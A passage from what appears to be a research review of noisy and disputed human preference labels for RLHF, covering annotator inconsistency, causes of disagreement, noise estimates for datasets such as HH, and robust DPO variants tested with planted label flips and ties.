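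Inconsistency can also be random or systematic. On one equivalent PluriHarms pair, about finding security flaws in software, 22% of annotators changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the average moved by only 1 point because the changes cancelled out. On another, about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% changed their rating by more than 30 points and the average moved by 15. Collecting more labels would help with the random changes but not with the systematic shift.

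Filtering out inconsistent annotators can introduce bias. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. The researchers also simulated votes by groups of five annotators. Drawing voters only from the more consistent half changed the majority verdict on harm for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the other half changed it for 11.

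Those results use a different measure of inconsistency from the one in the table. It compares how much an annotator's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. An annotator who scores a mild privacy request at 20 and a severe one at 90 looks less consistent than someone who scores both at 90. Removing annotators like the first could discard the fine distinctions that critics of discounting want to keep. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency improves reward models. They found no small group of bad annotators to remove, since inconsistency varied gradually across annotators and demographic and psychological traits barely predicted it.

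### Strain on annotators

Working conditions might also change the judgements people make for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of methods that trains models on preference labels. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that annotators under sustained stress may come to favour responses that offer immediate comfort and validation. They took no measurements of annotators. The evidence they cite for psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and they acknowledge that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited.

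They calculate, using illustrative inputs, what would happen if the hypothesis were true. If annotators under strain supply 20% of the labels, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response, a pair that would otherwise split 50–50 splits 53–47, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12 in a Bradley–Terry model. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't remove this shift. Shared conditions also make the labels less informative. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and their judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.1, their labels are only as informative as those of about 48 independent people.

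Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also plan a pilot study that would give 200 prompts to three versions of the open model Tulu 3 and measure the emotional style of the responses. The pilot would test whether their measures work, but it couldn't show that stressed annotators caused any pattern it found. Their most direct prediction is that annotators' preference for validation grows with their exposure to distressing content. Testing that would require work records that companies keep private.

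### What models count as noise

Two recent papers estimate the noise in Anthropic's HH dataset, a widely used collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Fujisawa and colleagues estimate about 25%, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates 39%. Neither figure is a direct count of wrong labels.

Fujisawa and colleagues trained Phi-2, a small language model, on the raw HH data with Hölder-DPO, the loss that gives little weight to labels the model strongly contradicts. They then used the probability p that the trained model gave to each label. At their default setting of γ = 2, their estimate simplifies to

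estimated flip rate = 1 − (mean of p) · (mean of p²) / (mean of p³)

If the model gives a probability of 1 to three quarters of the labels and 0 to the rest, all three means are 0.75 and the estimate is 25%. The method then flags the 25% of pairs with the lowest p.

Most real pairs aren't that clear, and the formula can give a noise estimate above zero even when no labels are flipped. Suppose every pair has a reward gap of 1, every label records the annotator's real preference, and the model has learned the correct probabilities. The estimate is then 14%, because the formula partly counts real preferences for the lower-reward response as errors. If half the pairs have a gap of 3 and the other half are exact ties, the estimate is 17%. Some of the 25% for HH could therefore come from close calls.

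Fujisawa and colleagues checked the method on data with deliberately flipped labels, but the results don't settle this. In a test on film reviews, they first removed pairs with small reward gaps, which left few close calls to distort the estimate. With 40% of labels flipped, the estimate was still only 24% at the default setting, and it rose to 44% when γ was raised to 8. The estimates were nearly perfect on a curated version of HH, but its preferred responses came from GPT-4, which probably made them easier to recognise.

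Another possible explanation is that annotators judged some of the flagged pairs in the original HH data on harmlessness. Fujisawa and colleagues inspected these pairs and found many prompts that a model should refuse, but where both responses supplied information. In one, a user asks how to snort cocaine at a party. Both responses comply, and the annotator rejected the one that offered pictures or a video. Fujisawa and colleagues count this as a flipped label because the rejected response was more helpful. But HH also covers harmlessness, so an annotator who thought the less informative response was safer may have chosen as intended.

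Removing the flagged pairs still improved training. Fujisawa and colleagues trained models with several losses on the original and cleaned data, then asked GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to compare the models' answers with the preferred responses in the dataset. Every method had a higher win rate after cleaning. Plain DPO and Dr. DPO trained on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO trained on the original data. Fujisawa and colleagues show the gains only in a chart. The result suggests that training on the flagged pairs was harmful, but it doesn't show that their labels were wrong. If both responses help with a request that the model should refuse, training on either as the winner could make the model worse.

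Pan and colleagues calculated the 39% differently, using Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags labels when a classifier's predictions contradict them. It flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that HH has 160,800 training pairs, exactly half the number of samples, and Pan and colleagues define their task as scoring one response at a time. The 39% therefore appears to be a share of individual responses, with each chosen response labelled good and each rejected one labelled bad. The flagged responses could belong to between 39% and 78% of the pairs.

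Splitting pairs in this way creates apparent errors even when every comparison is correct. Suppose half of all responses are good and half are poor, and developers pair them at random. Half of the pairs will contain two responses of the same kind. In a pair of good responses, the slightly worse one gets the label "bad", and in a pair of poor responses, the slightly better one gets the label "good". A perfect judge of individual responses would therefore dispute a quarter of all the labels. These labels come from the pairs that record finer distinctions, so a developer who deleted them would lose much of that information.

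The results for other datasets fit this explanation. Pan and colleagues flagged 1.4% of samples in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer and 6.1% in UltraFeedback. All three include ratings of individual responses, whereas HH records only which response won. The lower rates might also come from more careful annotation, so we can't tell from these figures how much of HH's 39% comes from splitting the pairs. The highest figure, 48%, was for SHP, another dataset of human preferences.

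The two HH estimates, 25% and 39%, use different models, and one covers pairs while the other appears to cover single responses. They therefore can't be treated as a range that contains the true flip rate. Either estimate can also count correct labels as errors and miss errors that the model has learned to reproduce.

Checking labels with a separate reward model has the same weakness. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) applied one to several popular preference datasets and found a "non-negligible number of cases" in which it scored the rejected response higher. The paper treats these pairs as potentially mislabelled, but the reward model may be wrong instead, as it was in the example from Huang and colleagues.

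## Why annotators disagree

Two annotators who choose different responses may want different things from an answer, or one of them may have missed a mistake or clicked the wrong button. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, traces it to the material, such as an ambiguous text; the task, such as a confusing interface; and the annotators themselves. It also separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn. Discounting pairs on which annotators disagree is easier to defend if the variation is mostly random.

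### What people disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in the individual labels behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose creators had published only combined labels. For MultiPref, 189 annotators judged about 10,000 pairs, with four annotators per pair. They could call a tie or mark one response as slightly or significantly better. For HelpSteer2, about 1,000 annotators in the United States covered 12,000 pairs, with three to five per pair. They scored each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger one as significant.

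Annotator agreement was low in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with weighted kappas of 0.27 and 0.39 respectively. Weighted kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, but left out pairs on which everyone had called a tie or stated only a slight preference. By this rule, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. The rule removes many near-ties, but a pair still counts if only one side has a strong preference, such as when one annotator significantly prefers A and three slightly prefer B. Pairs with significant preferences in both directions make up only about 28% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and just over 60% of those in HelpSteer2.

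Zhang and colleagues then sorted the causes into ten categories. Disagreement over a pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | What annotators differed over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Mostly creative writing | 14% | 22% |
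| Complexity | How technical to be | 10% | 10% |
| Underspecified prompt | What the user was asking for | 20% | 22% |
| Safety | Refusals or warnings on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Claims that the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

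Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between annotators come from individual preferences, not annotator error. They report that matters of taste or an underspecified prompt influenced over 75% of disagreements. For example, one MultiPref prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the responses ran to 356 and 53 words. A HelpSteer2 prompt told the model to pretend to be a database server. In one response the model described itself as a server, while in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

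The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is stronger than for the second. The researchers developed the categories on 100 pairs from each dataset, and three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each with moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2). With 50 pairs, a share of 38% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so the ranking of the smaller causes is uncertain. More importantly, none of the ten categories covers careless or accidental choices, so the study can't show how many labels are flipped. The "errors" category is for mistakes in the responses, which some annotators missed or minded less than others did.

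Annotators with identical tastes can disagree by chance, so a plausible reason for a disagreement doesn't prove that their tastes differ. Under the Bradley–Terry model, four such people won't all agree 71% of the time on a pair with a reward gap of 1. If one response happens to be longer, a coder could attribute the disagreement to length. Chance is a less likely explanation when people significantly prefer opposite responses.

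### Whether tastes persist

If disagreement comes from taste, each annotator should favor the same kinds of responses across many pairs. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What's In My Human Feedback?* using Community Alignment, a preference dataset that records which annotator made each choice. They trained a small network to find features on which paired responses differ, such as the use of lists, and estimated how strongly each feature affected each annotator's choices.

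Annotators differed most over paragraphs and bullet points. The average effect of paragraphs was −0.37 in log-odds, with a standard deviation of 0.42 across annotators. Most people preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. The next most divisive features had standard deviations of about 0.22, and some of them concerned values. One was an emphasis on environmental sustainability, which had an average effect of −0.28. If individual effects follow a bell curve, about 10% of annotators favoured responses with that emphasis. These annotators may not have disagreed with the others about the environment, because Movva and colleagues found that sustainability was often irrelevant to the prompts.

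Learning each annotator's taste for paragraphs improved predictions of that person's later choices by up to 1.1 percentage points on a standard accuracy measure. So the taste lasts from one pair to the next, but on its own it explains little of the disagreement.

In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), readers compared stories overall and on separate qualities. They often disagreed because some valued clear narrative more and others emotional immediacy. For six of seven readers, choices on one quality matched their overall choices well, with kappas of 0.47 to 0.83. Random clicking wouldn't produce that agreement, but readers who like a story may also rate each of its qualities more highly.

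### Experts with different standards

One might expect professional training to reduce disagreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. The responses came from four models, and the psychiatrists didn't know which model had written each one. After a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales, each psychiatrist scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and potential harm.

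Agreement between annotators was poor on every factor. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between responses, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and researchers usually treat anything below 0.40 as poor. Annotators disagreed more on responses about suicidal thoughts, where scores deviated from their average by 0.60 points, than on responses about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, where they deviated by 0.46. Disagreement was slightly higher still for responses about hallucinations, although the paper describes suicide and self-harm as the most divisive topics.

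In interviews, the psychiatrists described different approaches. Expert A asked first whether a response could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, and considered a safe but cold answer a failure. Expert C emphasised cultural context and gave the lowest ratings overall. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the experts have coherent but incompatible clinical frameworks, and that averaging their scores produces a standard none of them holds.

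The experts agreed least on "boundaries", which covers how clearly a response explains the limits of an AI system. Expert C gave a high score only if the response reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Expert A required only that the response suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Their standards differed, but part of the difference may come from how they read the instructions, since the written scale required a "clear role statement" for a score of 4.

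The scores also exaggerate how much the experts would disagree in a comparison, because a constant difference in strictness disappears when annotators choose between two responses. Expert C gave 92% of the responses a 2 for boundaries. If C had compared random pairs on that factor, about 85% would have been ties, because both responses would have scored 2. Jafari and colleagues point out that when A gave a 4, C gave a 2 in 96% of cases, but that is only slightly above C's overall rate. The two experts applied different thresholds, but these figures don't show that they ranked responses in opposite orders.

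C's high harm scores are also doubtful evidence for the frameworks. Jafari and colleagues say the scores show that C saw more danger in the responses, which would fit C's strictness elsewhere. On their printed scale, however, 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C saw the least danger of the three. Each psychiatrist also rated each response only once, so the study can't separate differences between experts from an expert's own inconsistency. With three participants, it shows that experts can hold conflicting standards but not how common such conflicts are.

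### Age, politics and country

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) measured how preferences vary between groups. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, who each talked to two anonymous models at once and chose the better one or called a tie. Among 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked second among British people aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 and over.

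Ranks can make small differences look large. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight change in preferences could move one of them several places. The study also compares whole models, so it doesn't show whether age groups differ over values, tone or length.

For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using everyday prompts with responses chosen to express different values. For example, one response to a message about grief might offer religious comfort, while another might be secular. The main contrasts were between secular and traditional values, and between individual autonomy and economic or physical security. Preferences centred on balanced responses in every country, but each country also had many people on both sides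 of both contrasts. Someone's country is therefore a poor guide to which response they will prefer.

People who share a language can also disagree sharply. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), native Arabic speakers rated the cultural appropriateness of model responses from 1 to 5. Each of the 50 most disputed responses received at least one 1 and one 5. The researchers selected these responses because raters disagreed about them, so the sample doesn't show how common such splits are.

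PRISM, the dataset of scored chatbot conversations that Ghafouri and colleagues searched for inconsistent ratings, is less informative about groups than its reach suggests. It covers 1,500 people in 75 countries, but *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports that they skew young, white and educated. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), PRISM's creators also told the models to keep responses under 50 words, partly so that length wouldn't sway the ratings. That limits what PRISM can show about verbosity, the most common source of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) still found that one group of PRISM participants favoured concise answers while another often wanted more detail. However, the comparison used only 30 pairs for one group and 80 for the other, and the researchers chose those pairs by which models each group favoured or rejected.

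### Values, taste and error

Annotators' disagreements about verbosity, format, aesthetics and complexity are mostly matters of taste. Disagreements about safety and refusals come closest to being about values, though two polite refusals may differ only in tone. When a prompt is underspecified, each annotator may be right about a different reading of the request, so their disagreement reflects neither taste nor values.

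By this division, values contribute to the disagreement in 20% to 41% of MultiPref's diverging pairs, depending on how much the categories overlap, or about 8% to 16% of all its pairs. In HelpSteer2, they contribute in about 4% of diverging pairs, or 1% of all pairs. The prompts probably explain much of this difference, since MultiPref includes requests from an Anthropic dataset about harmlessness. Mistakes in the responses contribute to the disagreement in 5% to 6% of all pairs in both datasets. The majority vote may be wrong on these pairs, because a minority may have noticed an error that the others missed.

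Discounting divided pairs in HelpSteer2 would therefore mostly remove evidence about length and layout, while in MultiPref it would also remove many disagreements about when and how to refuse. These estimates are approximate because they rest on the same small sample of hand-coded pairs.

### Telling a split from a tie

Developers who keep only an average rating can't tell whether annotators disagreed sharply or all saw little difference between the responses, and only sharp disagreement can reflect a conflict of values. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that HelpSteer2 originally provided only mean scores. HelpSteer2's creators had also excluded pairs with high disagreement, which removed many of the sharp disagreements but not the pairs that everyone considered a tie.

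Standard reward models make a different mistake by scoring responses far apart even when annotators are split. In *Diverging Preferences*, a reward model trained to predict combined HelpSteer2 scores rated the two responses 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they were sharply divided, and 0.86 when most had called a tie. A developer who filtered out pairs with small score differences would therefore discard more of the ties than of the divided pairs, and the divided pairs that remained would train the model towards one side.

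The researchers tested whether small score differences could identify pairs that sharply divided annotators. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random divided pair above a random agreed one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Their Bradley–Terry reward models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, so small differences identified divided pairs slightly less well than guessing. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority label didn't help.

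They did better with a reward model that predicts a range of opinions. It gives each response a mean reward μ and a standard deviation σ, and assumes that annotators' preferences between A and B follow a bell curve:

mean = μ(A) − μ(B)

variance = σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2ρ · σ(A) · σ(B)

where ρ reflects how similarly annotators judge the two responses. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one of 1.5 or more as a significant preference, and anything between as a slight one. If the mean is zero and the standard deviation of the difference is 0.4, the model predicts 79% ties and almost no significant preferences. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts 20% ties and 45% significant preferences, half in each direction. A single reward for each response can't express that distinction.

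This model detected divided pairs on MultiPref with an AUROC of 0.62, against 0.46 for a Bradley–Terry model, and was just as accurate at predicting which response people preferred. On HelpSteer2, a related model that predicts how many annotators will give each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.65, against 0.49. But a detector that ranks a divided pair above an agreed one only 62% or 65% of the time will make many mistakes. It also learns how widely labels vary, so careless annotators could make a pair look divided.

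AI judges also hide disagreement among annotators. When comparing MultiPref responses, a judge picked a winner in 76% of the pairs that sharply divided people, about as often as when people agreed (73%) and far more often than when most people called a tie (43%). Where annotators were divided over whether to comply with a request or refuse, the judge favoured compliance by 68% to 18%. A developer who used only that judge's labels would see a consistent preference and no sign that people disagreed.

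### Do close calls hold the subtle value distinctions?

Critics of discounting argue that close calls contain the finer distinctions of value. A pair can show such a distinction only if its responses differ on the value in question, and many don't. In the survey by Petrova and colleagues, participants called a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, but called an overall tie in only 10%. They usually had an overall preference, then, without seeing an ethical difference. The researchers suggest that the models may have become similarly safe, or that ordinary conversations rarely test these qualities.

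Zhang, Milli and colleagues came closer to a direct test. They took prompts from PRISM and had an AI judge choose whichever response better expressed a given value, such as tradition. Responses from ordinary sampling tended to express the same values, so the choice was often close. Models trained on those choices barely shifted towards the chosen value, even when the responses came from 21 different models. The researchers then asked one model to write four responses with diverse values. Models trained on choices among these responses expressed the chosen value better than the original model in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons.

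The judge sometimes chose wrongly, probably more often when the responses were nearly identical, so the experiment doesn't prove that such pairs contain no information about values. But it is evidence against keeping close calls on the assumption that they must contain it. The models learned most about values from pairs whose responses clearly differed. If people with opposing values labelled those pairs, their votes could still average to a tie.

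## Experiments with planted errors and ties

Nobody knows exactly which labels in a real preference dataset are wrong, so researchers often test robust losses by planting errors. They swap the labelled winner and loser in a known share of pairs, train one model with plain DPO and others with the robust losses, and compare the results. They can also check whether a method found the swapped pairs, because they know which ones they swapped.

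This design tests whether a loss withstands random errors at a known rate. Real errors are often less random, such as when an annotator habitually favours long answers. The "clean" data in these experiments also contains some errors before any are planted.

The meaning of a win rate also depends on which model the robust model is compared with. Some experiments compare it with DPO trained on the original labels, so a win rate of 50% means it did as well as DPO would have done without the planted errors. Others compare it with DPO trained on the same damaged data, so its win rate can rise simply because DPO got worse.

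### Flipped labels in language-model training

Luo and colleagues used the first kind of reference to test RW-DPO, which lowers a pair's reliability weight when the model contradicts the label. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, flipped up to 30% of the labels at random, and ran each setting with three random seeds. Each trained model answered 2,000 prompts, and a Skywork reward model compared its answers with those of a model trained with DPO on the original labels. The researchers supplied cDPO and rDPO with the true flip rate, which a developer wouldn't normally know.

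| Win rate (%) against DPO on original labels | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

DPO lost about 15 points as the flip rate rose to 30%. Using the known flip rate helped rDPO recover part of that loss, but cDPO did worse than uncorrected DPO. RW-DPO and PLC-DPO stayed at 53% to 55% throughout. RW-DPO's apparent improvement at 30% is probably due to chance, since its three runs there had a standard deviation of 2.9 points.

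These models made two passes over the data, and the second pass affected the results. After one pass, measured against the same reference, RW-DPO fell from 48.8% without flips to 31.6% at a 30% flip rate, and PLC-DPO fell from 48.5% to 32.6%. DPO started lower and fell less, from 37.8% to 26.4%. Both robust methods use the model's own margins to judge labels, and those margins are not very informative until the model has learned something.

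In their own test of PLC-DPO, Cho and colleagues trained the same model for one pass on a dataset about three times as large. They again compared each method with DPO trained on unflipped labels, using 80 prompts from the Vicuna test set. As the flip rate rose from 5% to 30%, PLC-DPO went from 67% to 62%, peaking at 71% when the rate was 20%. ROPO went from 56% to 57%, and Dr. DPO fell from 51% to 34%.

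With 80 prompts, each of these figures has a standard error of about 5 points. Training adds more variation. When Cho and colleagues repeated runs on unflipped data with three seeds, PLC-DPO's Vicuna scores had a standard deviation of 7 points, and plain DPO averaged only 41% against one of its own runs. The gap between PLC-DPO and ROPO at 30% could be luck, but the 28-point gap between PLC-DPO and Dr. DPO is much less likely to be.

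Cho and colleagues also flipped labels in two other datasets, Nectar and ORPO-mix, this time comparing each method with DPO trained on the same flipped data. At a 30% flip rate, PLC-DPO won 72% of comparisons on Nectar and 70% on ORPO-mix, ROPO won 69% on both, and Dr. DPO won 54% and 52%. PLC-DPO was level with DPO before the flips, so its win rate rose partly because DPO got worse.

### RW-DPO misses most of the flips

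In its second pass through the data, RW-DPO discounted 13% to 18% of the pairs. These included about 30% of the flipped labels, but also 11% to 13% of the good ones. At a flip rate of 20%, it discounted roughly 1,200 of the 3,970 flipped labels and about 1,800 good ones. Half of the discounted labels were wrong only at a flip rate of 30%.

RW-DPO can reverse labels, but the settings in these runs prevented it. A reliability weight of 0.5 removes a label's influence, and even the most strongly contradicted labels kept a weight of at least 0.54. The model trained on most of the flipped labels at full weight, yet it beat DPO trained on the original labels.

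PLC-DPO's corrections were less accurate still. Luo and colleagues used the final model to calculate how much weight PLC-DPO gave to the reverse of each label. This weight averaged 10% to 12%. At the three flip rates, 10%, 20% and 30% of it fell on flipped pairs, exactly what random placement would give. For RW-DPO, theproportions were 26%, 43% and 51%. Cho and colleagues report better detection in their own run with 20% of labels flipped, where PLC-DPO gave the reverse label more weight for a flipped pair than for an unmodified one 73% of the time.

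If PLC-DPO can match RW-DPO while placing its corrections at random, finding the flipped labels can't fully explain its success. Both methods also beat DPO on data with no planted flips. Those gains may come from handling errors already in UltraFeedback, or from some change to training that improves the answers regardless of label errors. The win rates alone can't separate these explanations.

### Tests on pairs with clear winners

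Fujisawa and colleagues tested Hölder-DPO by training GPT-2 Large to continue the openings of film reviews. A sentiment classifier scored how positive each continuation was. They used that score as the true reward both to label pairs and to evaluate the trained models, so they didn't need a separate judge. They flipped 10% to 40% of the labels on 10,000 training pairs and repeated each run ten times. Hölder-DPO earned a higher average reward than DPO, cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO at every flip rate, and its average reward fell only slightly as the rate rose.

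It was also good at finding the flips. With 40% of labels flipped, the default setting caught about 55% of the flips and wrongly flagged only 3% of the good pairs. A more aggressive setting, γ = 8, caught about 86% but wrongly flagged 16% of the good pairs.

These figures are much better than RW-DPO's on UltraFeedback, but the task was easier. Fujisawa and colleagues had already removed the small-gap pairs, and they always labelled the higher-scoring response as the winner. This ruled out upsets, so a label that contradicted a well-trained model was almost certainly a flip. The test doesn't show how Hölder-DPO treats near-ties, or whether a model trained with it can still tell the two responses in such a pair apart.

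The dialogue test had a similar limitation because it used the curated version of HH, whose GPT-4 answers are probably easy to recognise. Fujisawa and colleagues trained two small models on 42,500 of these pairs, and GPT-4 judged the models' answers against its own. Hölder-DPO had the highest win rate with both models, slightly above 50% with Phi-2. Hölder-DPO also identified the flipped pairs almost perfectly.

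A third test used larger models and multilingual conversations, with 40% of labels flipped. Hölder-DPO won 63% and 65% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred answers, compared with 61% and 62% for Dr. DPO and 58% and 60% for DPO. Because the test used only one flip rate, it can't show how much of the damage from flipped labels Hölder-DPO undid.

### Planted ties

Planted ties instead test whether a method avoids learning a preference where none exists. Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose two responses had equal scores, and chose the labelled winner at random. They compared PLC-DPO and RE-PO, which has no tie state, with DPO trained on the same data.

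| Share of planted ties | RE-PO win rate | PLC-DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46.8% | 58.3% |
| 5% | 45.1% | 60.7% |
| 10% | 44.9% | 59.7% |
| 20% | 51.3% | 64.4% |
| 30% | 51.6% | 68.5% |

PLC-DPO led RE-PO by 11.5 points with no planted ties and by 16.9 points at 30% planted ties, so about two-thirds of its final lead was present without them. The win rates are measured against DPO trained on the same damaged data, so their rise doesn't show that PLC-DPO maintained its quality.

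The tie state doesn't seem to have contributed much. When Cho and colleagues applied a model trained on the original data to the planted ties, PLC-DPO gave the tie state an average share of only 9.4%, compared with 8.4% on other pairs. The flip state's share rose more, from 12.7% on other pairs to 19.4% on the planted ties, where the clean state still had 71%. During training with 5% ties, the clean share minus the flip share, which measures the net push towards the label, shrank by a factor of 4.5 on the planted ties. PLC-DPO can do this without the tie state, because the best margin for a pair split evenly between the clean and flip states is 0.

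Cho and colleagues also ran an ablation, removing parts of the method one at a time. The scores are average win rates against DPO on four sets of prompts.

| Version of PLC-DPO | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 59.0% |
| No tie state | 57.6% |
| Down-weighting only | 53.4% |
| No flip state | 51.6% |
| No warm-up or confidence check | 48.9% |

Down-weighting uncertain pairs gained 3.4 points over DPO, while the full method gained 9. Most of the difference came from reversing labels, since removing the tie state lowered the gain by only 1.4 points. This supports Cho and colleagues' objection that discounting a flipped label wastes the information in it.

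However, the ablation has two weaknesses as evidence. Its training data contained no planted errors, so nobody knows which of the reversed labels were wrong. The researchers also reported it only on the prompt sets where the full method showed the clearest trend. On two other sets, the same model lost to DPO, winning 42.5% and 45.8% of comparisons. RW-DPO is also a counterexample, since it used down-weighting alone and matched PLC-DPO in Luo and colleagues' runs.

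### The price of robustness on clean data

A method designed for data with errors can do harm when the data contain few. Luo and colleagues measured this in simulations where known weights on each response's features determined people's preferences. The table gives the distance between the learned and true weights as a fraction of the true weights' length, so lower is better.

| Method | No flips | 20% flipped at random |
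|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| RW-DPO | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| PLC-DPO | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Exact likelihood for a fixed flip rate | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| rDPO | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Trimming the least likely labels | 0.72 | 0.30 |

At a flip rate of 20%, the robust methods were almost equally good and far better than DPO. Without flips, DPO was the most accurate, and trimming was more than four times as far from the truth. That fits Čížek's finding that the least likely labels in clean data are genuine upsets. The researchers tuned every method on a separate set of clean labels, so a developer without such a set might lose more accuracy.

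The clearest example in a practical task is DPO-PRO, a method from *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) that directly discounts pairs with close votes. It starts from the share of votes for each response and trains against the worst plausible error in that share, allowing larger errors when the vote is close. At the strength the paper uses for this task, the model's optimal margin is exactly 0 on any pair with 35% to 65% support, so DPO-PRO trains these pairs as ties. It treats a 70–30 split as about 55–45.

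The task was to turn a health worker's priorities, such as favouring young and low-income mothers, into a scoring rule for allocating phone calls. An AI judge voted ten times on each pair of candidate rules. To add noise, the researchers mixed each vote share with its reverse, so 30% noise turned a unanimous vote into 70–30.

| Method | No noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.0% | 45.0% |
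| Dr. DPO | 40.0% | 54.8% |
| DPO-PRO | 35.3% | 63.9% |

DPO-PRO scored 20 points below DPO without noise and 19 points above it with noise. Adding noise raised DPO-PRO's own score by 29 points and Dr. DPO's by 15. A robust method should lose less than DPO when the labels get worse, but worse labels don't usually improve a model, so variation between runs or in the judge's decisions may account for much of the result.

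On UltraFeedback, the same researchers found a smaller loss in performance without noise. The strongest version of DPO-PRO won 27.2% of comparisons and DPO won 29.8%, according to the reward model that also supplied the training labels. At 60% noise, DPO-PRO won 24.1% and DPO won 21.8%. But that much noise reverses the majority on every pair, so a model does best by ignoring the labels. It also puts every vote share between 40% and 60%, a range in which the strongest version treats all pairs as ties. Its advantage resembles that of an estimator that sets every slope to zero, which bad data can't affect because the estimator learns nothing from any data.

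Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, show that stronger protection makes models rank responses less well when the training data is clean. They trained on rankings of four responses instead of single pairs. Their robust loss gives a share ρ of its weight to the ranking that is least likely under the model. With only two responses, this is the same as mixing DPO with a fixed share of PLC-DPO's tie training. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one, to measure how well the trained models ranked responses. On clean data, a small Qwen model scored 0.29 with no protection, 0.26 with ρ = 0.1, 0.21 with ρ = 0.3 and 0.13 with ρ = 0.5.

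How much discounting hurts can also vary with the dataset. In Cho and colleagues' tests without planted flips, ROPO won 50% of comparisons with DPO on ORPO-mix but only 26% on Nectar. With 30% of Nectar's labels flipped, it won 69%. A developer who doesn't know the flip rate in their own data therefore can't tell from the tests on flipped data whether ROPO would help.

### Random flips and flips on close calls

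Most experiments flip every pair with the same probability. If people make more mistakes on close calls, those tests include too many obvious errors, which are the easiest to detect. In Luo and colleagues' simulations, RW-DPO caught 70% of flips when they could fall on any pair with a gap of at least 1.5, and 98% when they fell only on pairs with a gap of at least 4.5. In both cases, it flagged about 1% of good pairs or fewer. Luo and colleagues conclude that no method can undo flips on close calls.

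Cho and colleagues found a similar weakness when they planted flips on pairs they describe as hard. With 5% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO gave the flip state an average share of 7% on the planted flips and 28% on the other pairs, when the planted flips should have had the higher share. It ranked a planted flip above an unmodified pair only 29% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. This rose to 59% at a flip rate of 30%. One possible reason is that the model's margins already contradicted many of the original labels on these pairs, so flipping the labels made them match the margins.

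Wu, Qian and colleagues compared errors on close calls with more serious ones. In one version of UltraFeedback, they swapped the two neighbours with the closest scores in each ranking of four responses. In another, they moved a lower-ranked response to the top. They then tested the models on unaltered rankings. The results below are for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the listwise version is the one without protection.

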